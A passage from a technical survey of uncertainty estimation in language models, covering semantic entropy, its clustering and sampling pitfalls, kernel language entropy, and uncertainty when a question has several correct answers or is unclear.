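Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an option, and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral text such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral text, while "puddle" has 0.01 and 0.001. "Puddle" has the higher raw probability, but "whirlpool bath" has the higher score, 200 against 10. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent and on CommonsenseQA from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent. On the easier part of ARC, another science test, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent.

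A gain in accuracy does not prove that competing wordings caused the original errors. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out that the formula also penalises any answer that is right for many questions, because it is probable after the neutral text too. They measured the competition more directly by adding up the probabilities of the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if all of those strings were other words for "puddle", that answer's total would rise only to 0.45, and the prediction would stay the same. In general, competition cannot change a prediction when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two.

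Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the answer options in the prompt and added worked examples to raise the options' total probability. When models trained to follow instructions were given two examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5 per cent of their predictions on each of three test sets. But for OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, which had only next-token training, listing the options substantially lowered accuracy even though it put much more probability on them.

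Moving probability from many unlisted strings to a few listed ones usually lowers the entropy over strings. For these two models, the prompt that concentrated the probability also made the answers worse, so a narrower distribution over strings did not indicate better knowledge.

### Entropy over meanings

A prompt can list the options of a multiple-choice question, but nobody can list every wording of a free answer. The alternative is to leave the model's strings as they are and compute the entropy over their meanings. If each string $S$ has exactly one meaning $C$, the chain rule splits the entropy into two parts:

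$$H(S) = H(C) + H(S \mid C)$$

The first part, $H(C)$, is the semantic entropy. The second, which produces the artifact, is the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced a way to estimate the first part in 2023. The same group revised it in *Nature* the following year, where Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe these steps:

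1. Sample several answers to the same question from the same model, changing only the random seed. The *Nature* paper uses ten.
2. Test whether pairs of answers entail each other. One answer entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. A separate language model makes this decision with the question in view, because "Paris" alone states nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".
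3. Form semantic clusters. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins an existing cluster if it and the cluster's first member entail each other. If it matches none, it starts a new one.
4. Give each cluster a probability. One version adds up the probabilities of the answers in the cluster and divides by the total for all clusters. The other, called discrete semantic entropy, uses the cluster's share of the sampled answers and needs no access to the model's probabilities.
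5. Compute the entropy of the cluster probabilities.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the question about France, each with a probability of 0.1. Nine mean Paris and one means Lyon. The entropy over strings is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. The entropy over meanings, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.33 nats. The difference of 1.98 nats comes from wording. It equals $0.9 \times \ln 9$ because the Paris meaning has a probability of 0.9, split equally among nine wordings.

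The entropy over strings would be 2.30 nats whether all ten answers meant Paris or each named a different city. The semantic entropy would be zero in the first case and 2.30 nats in the second.

### Adding probabilities or counting answers

The two versions of step 4 can give different results, because adding up probabilities covers only the wordings that appeared in the sample. Suppose the model has 100 equally likely ways to say Paris, with a total probability of 0.9, and one way to say Lyon, with a probability of 0.1. A sample with nine different Paris answers and one Lyon answer gives Paris a sum of only 0.081, compared with 0.1 for Lyon. After rescaling, the shares are 0.45 and 0.55, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Counting the answers gives the correct entropy of 0.33 nats. Adding up raw probabilities therefore makes the entropy depend again on how an answer's probability is split among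 its wordings. Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, call the original estimator of cluster probabilities biased and use counts instead.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform similarly. Their sums use length-normalised probabilities, each of which is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. These means vary much less between answers than the raw products do, so adding them up is probably close to counting the answers.

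The two papers also use different formulas for the last step. The 2023 formula, as printed, averages $-\ln p$ over the clusters with equal weight, which gives 1.20 nats for two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The 2024 formula weights each cluster by its probability and gives 0.33 nats.

### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four of Meta's open OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, significantly better than entropy over strings. They reported reaching the same conclusion when they changed the rule for counting an answer as correct, for instance to an exact match.

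A simpler score, the number of clusters among the ten answers, reached 0.79 on TriviaQA. The model's answers formed 1.89 clusters on average when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, where the averages were 1.27 and 1.77, the count reached only 0.66, so including the clusters' probabilities improved the score more.

Farquhar and colleagues focused on what they call confabulations, claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct "KRASG12 'C'" and sometimes the incorrect "KRASG12 'D'" under identical instructions. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of 400 questions about trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. The models received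 no supporting passages and had to answer in one brief but complete sentence.

Averaged over these 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over strings. Two other baselines scored about the same as string entropy. P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, scored 0.698 even with labelled examples in the prompt, and a probe trained on the final hidden state scored 0.687.

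The 0.10 difference between the two entropies is the best early evidence that the wording artifact harms error detection. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because semantic entropy also rescales the sampled probabilities to add up to one, while the string score does not. The answers were also full sentences, which can be worded in many ways, so clustering had more variation to remove than it would have had with one-word answers.

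Longer texts can also vary in which facts they include. When a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, without being unsure of either. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers per question and computed discrete semantic entropy over these and the original claim. By AUROC, this score detected false claims better than P(True) did, although P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once more than 20 per cent of the claims had been discarded.

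### Later comparisons

Semantic entropy has since become a common baseline for new methods, and its lead over P(True) has not held up everywhere. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, used the same five sources of questions. Averaging their published AUROCs over the five sets, for the two largest models, gives:

| Score | Llama 2 70B Chat | Falcon 40B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
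| Entropy over strings | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy still beats entropy over strings, by 0.06 and 0.08. But Farquhar and colleagues reported 0.78 to 0.81 for it across all the model families and sizes they studied, and in Nikitin and colleagues' tests it reaches only 0.70 with a model that both groups used. Nikitin and colleagues used a different entailment model and correctness judge, and they kept the supporting text for the mathematics questions. The published results do not show which of these changes mattered, but together they moved semantic entropy's score by about as much as the gap between semantic and string entropy in the *Nature* paper.

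Recent results on newer models are mixed. Liang and colleagues (2026) found that trained probes detected information about errors that semantic entropy did not capture, and Santilli and colleagues (2025) showed that the ranking of such methods depends on what is used to judge correctness. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) report that their modified version beats the original semantic entropy and six other baselines over 40 combinations of models and short-answer questions. However, they used the same older model families. Most of these comparisons were run by developers of a competing method, who also chose the settings.

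### When clusters are wrong

Entropy due to wording can be separated exactly from entropy due to meaning only if the clusters are right. Splitting answers with the same meaning into different clusters counts wording as disagreement and raises the score, while merging answers with different meanings hides disagreement and lowers it. In the example of ten answers, merging Lyon with Paris reduces the score from 0.33 nats to zero. If all ten answers mean Paris but one is put in its own cluster, the score rises from zero to 0.33 nats, the same as if that answer had been Lyon.

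Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model, DeBERTa, correctly classified whether two answers meant the same in 92.7 per cent of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent on CoQA. However, grouping ten answers by meaning requires nine comparisons even when all ten mean the same thing. If each comparison had a 0.927 probability of being correct, independently of the others, all nine would be correct only about half the time.

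Some mistakes come from the rule that entailment must hold in both directions, not from the entailment model. Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm formed two clusters and flagged a confabulation. Entropy over strings classified this case correctly. Farquhar and colleagues say that the difference between a date and a year is probably irrelevant here but would matter in other contexts.

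The same rule can separate an exact figure from a rounded one, because the exact figure entails the rounded one but not the reverse. It can also separate "I don't know" from a long reply that recommends consulting an expert, because neither strictly entails the other, although both decline to answer. Ten refusals in different words could therefore produce a high entropy. If the clustering merges them, the entropy is zero, the same as for ten identical correct answers, so a user of the score has to detect refusals separately.

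The order of the answers also affects the entropy, because the algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of a cluster. This shortcut is safe if entailment is transitive, meaning that two answers that match a third also match each other, but Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues note that the output of real entailment models is not perfectly transitive. Suppose answer B matches both A and C, but A and C do not match. The entropy is zero if B comes first, because all three answers join one cluster, but 0.64 nats if A comes first, because C ends up alone.

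A better entailment model avoids some of these errors. Farquhar and colleagues compared DeBERTa with general-purpose language models and chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with human raters'. But no model can determine whether the year and the date count as the same answer without a decision about how much precision the question requires.

### Clustering by distance

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) groups answers without using entailment. It converts each answer, together with its question, into an embedding and groups answers whose embeddings are close together. The paper reports a limited loss of performance compared with entailment-based clustering, in tests on four older models with about 7 billion parameters.

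Their method limits how far the answers in a cluster may lie from its most central answer, and the best limit was stricter for Falcon than for the chat version of Llama 2. For each model and question set, they tried many limits and kept the one with the highest AUROC. This requires answers already marked right or wrong, which the original semantic entropy does not need. It also selects the clusters that best predict errors, which may not be the ones that best match the answers' meanings.

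As described, the procedure puts all answers into one cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise it looks for at least two clusters. It would therefore split ten different sentences that all mean Paris, and part of the wording artifact would remain. This is less of a problem for one-word answers, which often become identical once the program converts them to lowercase and removes articles.

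### Similarity by degrees

Nikitin and colleagues avoid the choice between same and different. Their method, kernel language entropy, gives every pair of answers a similarity $s_{ij}$, typically between 0 for unrelated and 1 for identical, and arranges these in a table with one row and one column per answer. Dividing each entry by the number of answers $N$ gives the matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of this matrix are non-negative and add up to one, so they can take the place of probabilities:

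$$H(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

This quantity is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states. With two answers of similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$:

| Similarity of the two answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 |

Clustering allows only the top and bottom rows. A year and a full date could instead fall somewhere between them.

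Ordinary semantic entropy is a special case in which the matrix has one square block per cluster and zeros elsewhere. If a cluster has probability $p$ and contains $m$ answers, every entry in its block is $p/m$, and the block's only non-zero eigenvalue is $p$. Nine Paris answers and one Lyon answer give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is again 0.33 nats.

Nikitin and colleagues run an entailment model on each pair of answers in both directions. Each direction scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral relation and 0 for a contradiction, and the sum of the two scores is the strength of the link between the answers. A formula called the heat kernel then spreads similarity along these links, so two answers count as more similar if both resemble a third. A parameter sets how far the similarity spreads. At high values the entropy quickly falls to zero, so this parameter, like a clustering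 threshold, can change the entropy even when the answers stay the same.

Kernel language entropy predicted errors better than the baselines, including semantic entropy, across 60 combinations of 12 models and five question sets. Nikitin and colleagues attribute the gain to answers that are similar but not strictly equivalent.

Similar answers can still disagree, though. "KRASG12 'C'" and "KRASG12 'D'" are nearly identical as text, but only the first is the target of sotorasib. A score that treats them as close would hide the arbitrary error that Farquhar and colleagues want to detect. Entailment-based similarity offers some protection, because the entailment model may label the two answers as contradictory. An embedding trained to place related sentences close together might not separate them.

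### Too few answers

Ten samples can miss a meaning. If a model outputs Paris with a probability of 0.9 and Lyon with 0.1, all ten answers will be Paris in 35 per cent of cases, and the estimated entropy will then be zero. Averaged over all possible samples, discrete semantic entropy with perfect clustering gives 0.27 nats for ten answers and 0.22 for five, while the true value is 0.33. The estimate is too low on average because samples with too few Lyon answers lower it by more than the others raise it. Ten answers also can never give more than 2.30 nats, even if the model has hundreds of equally likely meanings.

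This bias affects the size of the score more than its ability to rank answers. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on questions from Google searches. The AUROC of the cluster probabilities hardly changed. Calibration improved with more samples, though the gains levelled off after about ten.

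Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues trace part of the problem to the rescaling in step 4. In their example, a model is asked which monarch's coronation William Walton wrote a march for, and its five sampled answers fall into four clusters. The sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other. Rescaling gives the clusters the same shares in both scenarios, so the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats each time, even though unseen answers have a total probability of 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

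Their correction leaves the probabilities unscaled and spreads the missing probability evenly over the meanings seen so far and one extra category for everything else. It also divides the probability of a vague answer such as "queen elizabeth" between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The corrected entropies are 1.27 and 1.52 nats, so the scenario with more unseen probability now has the higher score.

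The correction can overstate entropy because the missing probability includes unseen wordings of meanings already in the sample. If a sample contains ten different sentences that all mean Paris, each with a probability of 0.001, the other 0.99 is missing, and the method splits it evenly between "Paris" and "everything else". The resulting entropy is 0.69 nats, even though all of the model's possible answers may mean Paris. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested their method on answers that were as brief as possible, where a few strings can cover most of the probability. For full sentences, the correction would bring back much of the artifact that clustering removes.

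Park and Cho instead change how the model samples. When it is about to repeat a meaning, their program lowers the probability of the tokens that lead there. This finds rare meanings with fewer samples but makes them look too common, so they weight each answer by its original probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. If the alteration made a Lyon answer twice as likely, for example, that answer counts half as much. On four sets of questions, the method covered more clusters with the same number of samples and matched or surpassed the baselines. When the altered sampling differs a lot from the original, the weights can vary widely and make the estimate noisy, so Park and Cho add another statistical adjustment to reduce the noise.

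### Sampling temperature

Semantic entropy depends on the temperature used to sample the answers. Lamb and colleagues measured the effect of this temperature for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They judged correctness on the greedy answer, which is the same at every temperature, and changed only the temperature used to estimate the entropy. The table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy. For the last column, they fitted the temperature to a separate set of questions with known answers.

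| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD, with passages | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

The model's weights and the answers under test are the same across each row, so the differences come only from the shape of the sampled distribution. On TriviaQA, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 gained 0.08, nearly as much as semantic entropy's lead over string entropy in the *Nature* paper. Comparing two methods therefore means little if their samples were drawn at different temperatures.

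Changing the temperature affects the AUROC because it can reorder the questions by entropy. Suppose that on one question a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and forty others 0.01 each, and on a second question it gives two answers 0.5 each. At a temperature of 1, the entropies are 2.15 and 0.69 nats. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the first to 0.10 nats and leaves the second at 0.69. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the new order is better, because the question with lower entropy is now the one whose greedy answer is more likely to be right, with a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.5.

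A temperature can also be too low, because all samples then agree and the score is zero for every question. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results with OPT at 0.5, which they explained as a compromise between varied and accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. At each step, they sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, and within those only from the top tokens that make up 90 per cent of the probability. These limits remove much of the tail that a lower temperature would suppress, which may explain why they saw little effect.

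### Disagreement in meaning

If answers are clustered correctly by meaning, their wording no longer affects the score, so ten ways of saying Paris have a semantic entropy of zero. Any remaining entropy comes from differences in meaning. A model may split evenly between two candidate targets of the drug sotorasib because it lacks a fact, or between 13 and 17 because both are correct answers when it is asked for a prime number between 12 and 18. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A score of zero also doesn't guarantee a true answer, since a model that learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample.

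## Questions with several correct answers

A model asked to name one princess in the film *Frozen* may say Elsa in some samples and Anna in others. Both answers are right, like 13 and 17 in the prime-number question, but they differ in meaning, so the model's semantic entropy is above zero even if it knows everything about the film. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (*The Illusion of Certainty*, 2025) worked out when entropy can still indicate missing knowledge and tested common uncertainty scores on about 3,000 such questions.

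### Comparing a model with the true distribution

When a question has many correct answers, marking a model's answer right or wrong reveals little about what the model knows. Tomov and colleagues therefore compare two distributions over meanings: the model's own, $p$, and the true answer distribution, $p^*$. They estimate $p$ by sampling and clustering the model's answers. $p^*$ divides the probability among all the correct answers, so if only one answer is correct, it gets all of the probability. For the *Frozen* question, $p^*$ gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33.

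Their measure of total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two distributions, which splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

The entropy of the true distribution, $H(p^*)$, is the aleatoric uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one, and it grows when the model gives too little probability to answers that are likely under $p^*$. Unlike mutual information in an ensemble, it compares a model with the true distribution, so calculating it requires knowing $p^*$.

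### Why entropy works when one answer is correct

If a question has one correct answer $y^*$, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the KL divergence reduces to $-\ln p(y^*)$. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems that relate this quantity to the model's entropy.

The first theorem covers high entropy. A model with high entropy cannot give any answer a very high probability, and that includes the correct one. Let $\alpha$ be the largest probability that any of $K$ possible answers can have when the entropy is at least $\delta$. Then

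$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) \ge -\ln \alpha$$

With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, $\alpha$ is 0.80, so the KL divergence is at least 0.22 nats. With ten possible answers, $\alpha$ rises to 0.91 and the lower bound falls to 0.09 nats, because many unlikely answers can add up to the same entropy.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. The model has put most of its probability on one answer, but that answer may be wrong. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest probability that the top answer can have when the entropy is at most $\delta$, for any $\delta$ up to $\ln 2$. Let $\bar{L}$ be the average of $-\ln p(y^*)$ over all the questions. The second theorem states that

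$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{KL} \le -\ln\gamma \mid H(p) \le \delta\big) \ge 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p) \le \delta)}$$

For example, an entropy of at most 0.33 nats means the top answer has a probability of about 0.9 or more. Suppose 80 per cent of the questions have entropy this low and the average loss $\bar{L}$ is 0.3 nats. Then the KL divergence is at most 0.11 nats for at least 84 per cent of the low-entropy questions.

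The second theorem helps only if the model does well on average. If the average loss in the example were 2 nats, the right side would be negative and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The loss could be that high on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

### Why it fails when several answers may be correct

Both theorems require $p^*$ to put all its probability on one answer. Without this condition, no score calculated from $p$ alone can track the KL divergence. For any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the KL divergence is zero if $p^*$ equals $p$. If $p^*$ instead puts all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under $p$, which is at most $1/K$, the KL divergence is at least $\ln K$. The score is the same in both cases because $p$ is the same.

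The proof applies to entropy, the probability of the top answer and the number of clusters. The obstacle is that we don't know how ambiguous a question is. If we knew that $p^*$ was nearly uniform, entropy would be informative again, but in the opposite direction. A model with low entropy would have to be far from $p^*$, and one with high entropy would probably be close to it.

The *Frozen* question shows how far apart the two quantities can be. The table gives four imaginary models, the first of which matches $p^*$:

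| Probability of Elsa | Probability of Anna | Entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 2.45 |

The first model is far more uncertain than the third as measured by entropy, but it has no epistemic uncertainty as measured by KL divergence, while the third has a good deal.

One can object to this verdict because the third model always gives a correct answer, and a person who wants the name of one princess loses nothing if that answer is nearly always Elsa. The model may also have learned that Anna is a princess and answer correctly when asked about her. It counts as deficient only because the definition requires it to reproduce the proportions in $p^*$.

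The KL divergence can change even when the model's knowledge does not. If each name is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 turns the first model's probabilities into 0.80 and 0.20. This raises its KL divergence from zero to 0.05 nats, although the weights are the same. Tomov and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had zero entropy on most of the questions and a much higher average KL divergence than the base models. By this definition, post-training made the models less knowledgeable, but narrower distributions alone could produce the same increase in KL divergence.

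Proportions matter more for other questions. Tomov and colleagues give the example of drugs for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible answers but not equally likely. A model that could only produce metformin would leave out alternatives that a doctor might need.

The objection gives a reason to doubt that the low-entropy model lacks knowledge, but it does not affect the first row of the table. The model in that row splits its answers between two correct names and has an entropy of 0.63 nats, yet it lacks no knowledge, whether one judges it by proportions or by correctness.

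### Estimating the true distribution from Wikipedia

To measure the KL divergence, Tomov and colleagues needed a value of $p^*$ for real questions. They took questions from two collections, MAQA and AmbigQA, and had a language model rephrase each one to ask for a single answer. They then estimated how often English Wikipedia states each correct answer.

Their program split Wikipedia into about 65 million passages and searched for those that contain both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer. A passage can contain both without stating the fact, as when it describes Steve Jobs as Apple's chief executive but doesn't say that he founded the company. So a second language model checked whether each passage supported the answer. For the *Frozen* question, 188 passages supported Elsa and 91 supported Anna, which gives the shares of 0.67 and 0.33. For the question asking for one essential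 component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so $H(p^*)$ is 1.1 nats.

Discarding questions with an unsupported answer left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The average entropy of $p^*$ was 1.11 nats for MAQA and 0.64 for AmbigQA.

The argument for counting passages is that an ideal model would converge to the distribution of its training data. That data is not public, so Wikipedia stands in for it. Models also do better on facts that appear more often in the text. However, Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach this distribution even with unlimited data. Elsa may also appear in more passages only because writers have more to say about her, which is not a reason for a model to name her twice as often.

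They repeated the estimate with two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and obtained similar distributions in most cases. This makes it less likely that Wikipedia's peculiarities explain the results, but it doesn't test the main assumption, because all three estimates are based on how often a question's subject and an answer occur together.

### How the scores performed

The test used a concordance score, which is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher KL divergence. Its scale is the same as AUROC's. The comparison set was TriviaQA, whose questions were assumed to have one correct answer. These are the results for Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google:

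| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the top answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Neural-network probe on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Tomov and colleagues describe performance on ambiguous questions as close to random, which fits their results on MAQA better than those on AmbigQA. When the task was only to predict whether a question's KL divergence exceeded 0.69 nats, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.56 on MAQA and 0.75 on AmbigQA. They attribute the higher figure largely to AmbigQA questions whose true distribution has almost no entropy, meaning that they effectively have one correct answer.

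The contrast was greater in larger models. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models often put little probability on any correct answer and spread it over many wrong ones, so high entropy goes with a large KL divergence. Larger models are more likely to spread their probability over correct answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many scores tended to be higher where the KL divergence was lower.

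The size of these errors depends partly on the probability given to correct answers that never appear in the 30 samples used to estimate $p$. Each gets 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, so a model that outputs Elsa 30 times has a KL divergence of about 0.89 nats. With 0.001 instead, the divergence would be about 1.65 nats.

The ensemble consisted of Gemma 3-12B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B. With one correct answer, mutual information works because it can never exceed the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. High mutual information therefore implies high entropy, which by the first theorem implies a large KL divergence. With several correct answers, high entropy no longer implies a large KL divergence. Suppose half the members of an ensemble always answer the prime-number question with 13 and half with 17. Their mutual information is 0.69 nats, but if $p^*$ is an even split between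 the two answers, the average prediction matches it exactly. The mutual information reflects a real difference between the members, each of which is far from $p^*$, but averaging removes that difference.

The evidence on probes is weaker. Tomov and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict the KL divergence, and concluded that hidden states do not reliably encode it when answers are ambiguous. But the linear probe performed poorly even on TriviaQA, and for the base version of Qwen 2.5-14B it scored 0.65 on both TriviaQA and MAQA. Three-fold cross-validation also left each MAQA probe with only about 312 training questions, and a larger training set might have given better results.

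However, the earlier paper that introduced MAQA found that entropy and the consistency of answers remained robust estimators when questions had several answers, according to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026). But that experiment asked the model to list all the valid answers at once, so the model did not have to choose one.

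### Several answers and unclear questions

A question can also have several possible answers because it is unclear. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two correct answers and needs no clarification. "Who won the race?" has one answer for each race, and the user hasn't specified which race they mean. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations and scores answers by correctness, so its results do not depend on an estimate of $p^*$.

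They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. The first question in each set has one correct answer, and the second accepts any of several. The third is a version of the first with key information removed, so they count only a request for clarification as correct. The models answered the first two kinds with similar accuracy and at similar length, so neither accuracy nor length is likely to explain differences between those two kinds.

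The results use the prediction–rejection ratio, which reduces the accuracy–rejection curve to one number. It is 1 for a score that discards all the wrong answers first and 0 for random discarding. These are averages over five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3-70B:

| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
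| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

When several answers were correct, all 16 methods did worse because, as the *Frozen* example suggests, scores for correct answers rose and overlapped more with scores for wrong ones.

A ratio of 0.43 is still well above random. Tomov and colleagues' near-random result on MAQA is about how well entropy tracks the proportions in $p^*$. Entropy is clearly better at the more ordinary task of finding wrong answers, because a model's answers often vary even more when it has learned none of the correct ones than when it has learned several.

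Answers to unclear questions, by contrast, had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions, because the models almost never requested clarification and instead answered one interpretation, often consistently. Entropy can therefore be low when the user's meaning is unclear, and high when the model lacks no knowledge but the question has several correct answers. A single entropy threshold cannot correct both errors, because detecting unclear questions requires a lower threshold, while avoiding false alarms on questions with several correct answers requires a higher one.

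Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering and did not include reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Splitting the entropy with clarifications

A user can clarify a question without retraining the model. Hou and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, in a method that Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, describe and extend. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under test answers each of them several times. The entropy of all the answers together then splits into two parts:

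$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $C$ a clarification and $Y$ the answer. The first term measures how much the answers change from one clarification to another, and Hou and colleagues interpret it as aleatoric. The second is the average entropy that remains after clarification, which they interpret as epistemic. The equation is the one used for ensembles, with clarifications in place of models, but the labels are swapped. In an ensemble, the first term measures disagreement between models and counts as epistemic.

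The question "Who has won the most World Series?" could be about a team or a player. If the two readings are equally likely, and the model is certain about the team but split evenly between two players, the total entropy is 1.04 nats. The difference between the readings accounts for 0.69 nats, and the model's uncertainty about the player accounts for the remaining 0.35.

The method gives the wrong answer for the *Frozen* question. That question is already clear, so the first term is zero. For a model that matches $p^*$, the method then counts all 0.63 nats of entropy as epistemic. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that whenever a clarified question still has several possible answers, the second term is above zero even for a model with perfect knowledge.

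They therefore split the entropy into three terms by combining clarifications with an ensemble:

- Specification uncertainty measures how much an answer changes from one clarification to another within the same model. It is the expected gain from asking the user what they mean.
- Epistemic uncertainty measures how much the ensemble's members disagree after averaging over clarifications.
- Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy that remains within one model after one clarification.

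In their tests, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications per question, and the ensembles consisted mostly of fine-tuned versions of small Gemma models. The specification term had AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.67 for the two Gemma ensembles at identifying AmbigQA questions with more than one reading, while total entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 for both. The specification term did better at recognising passages from which the key information had been removed, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78.

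The other two terms did not measure what their names imply. On 830 AmbigQA questions with a single reading, the residual term of the smaller Gemma ensemble predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, while the epistemic term reached only 0.68. If these questions have one correct answer each, their true residual uncertainty is zero, so the residual term must mostly have measured missing knowledge. A likely reason is that versions of one model lack the same facts, so missing knowledge causes little disagreement between them. The ensemble's ordinary entropy, computed without any clarifications, did slightly better than the residual term, at 0.84.

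### Measuring the spread of interpretations

The answers may be unnecessary if the aim is only to detect unclear questions. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) apply semantic entropy to readings of the question. They generate clarifications, group those that mean the same and calculate the entropy over the groups.

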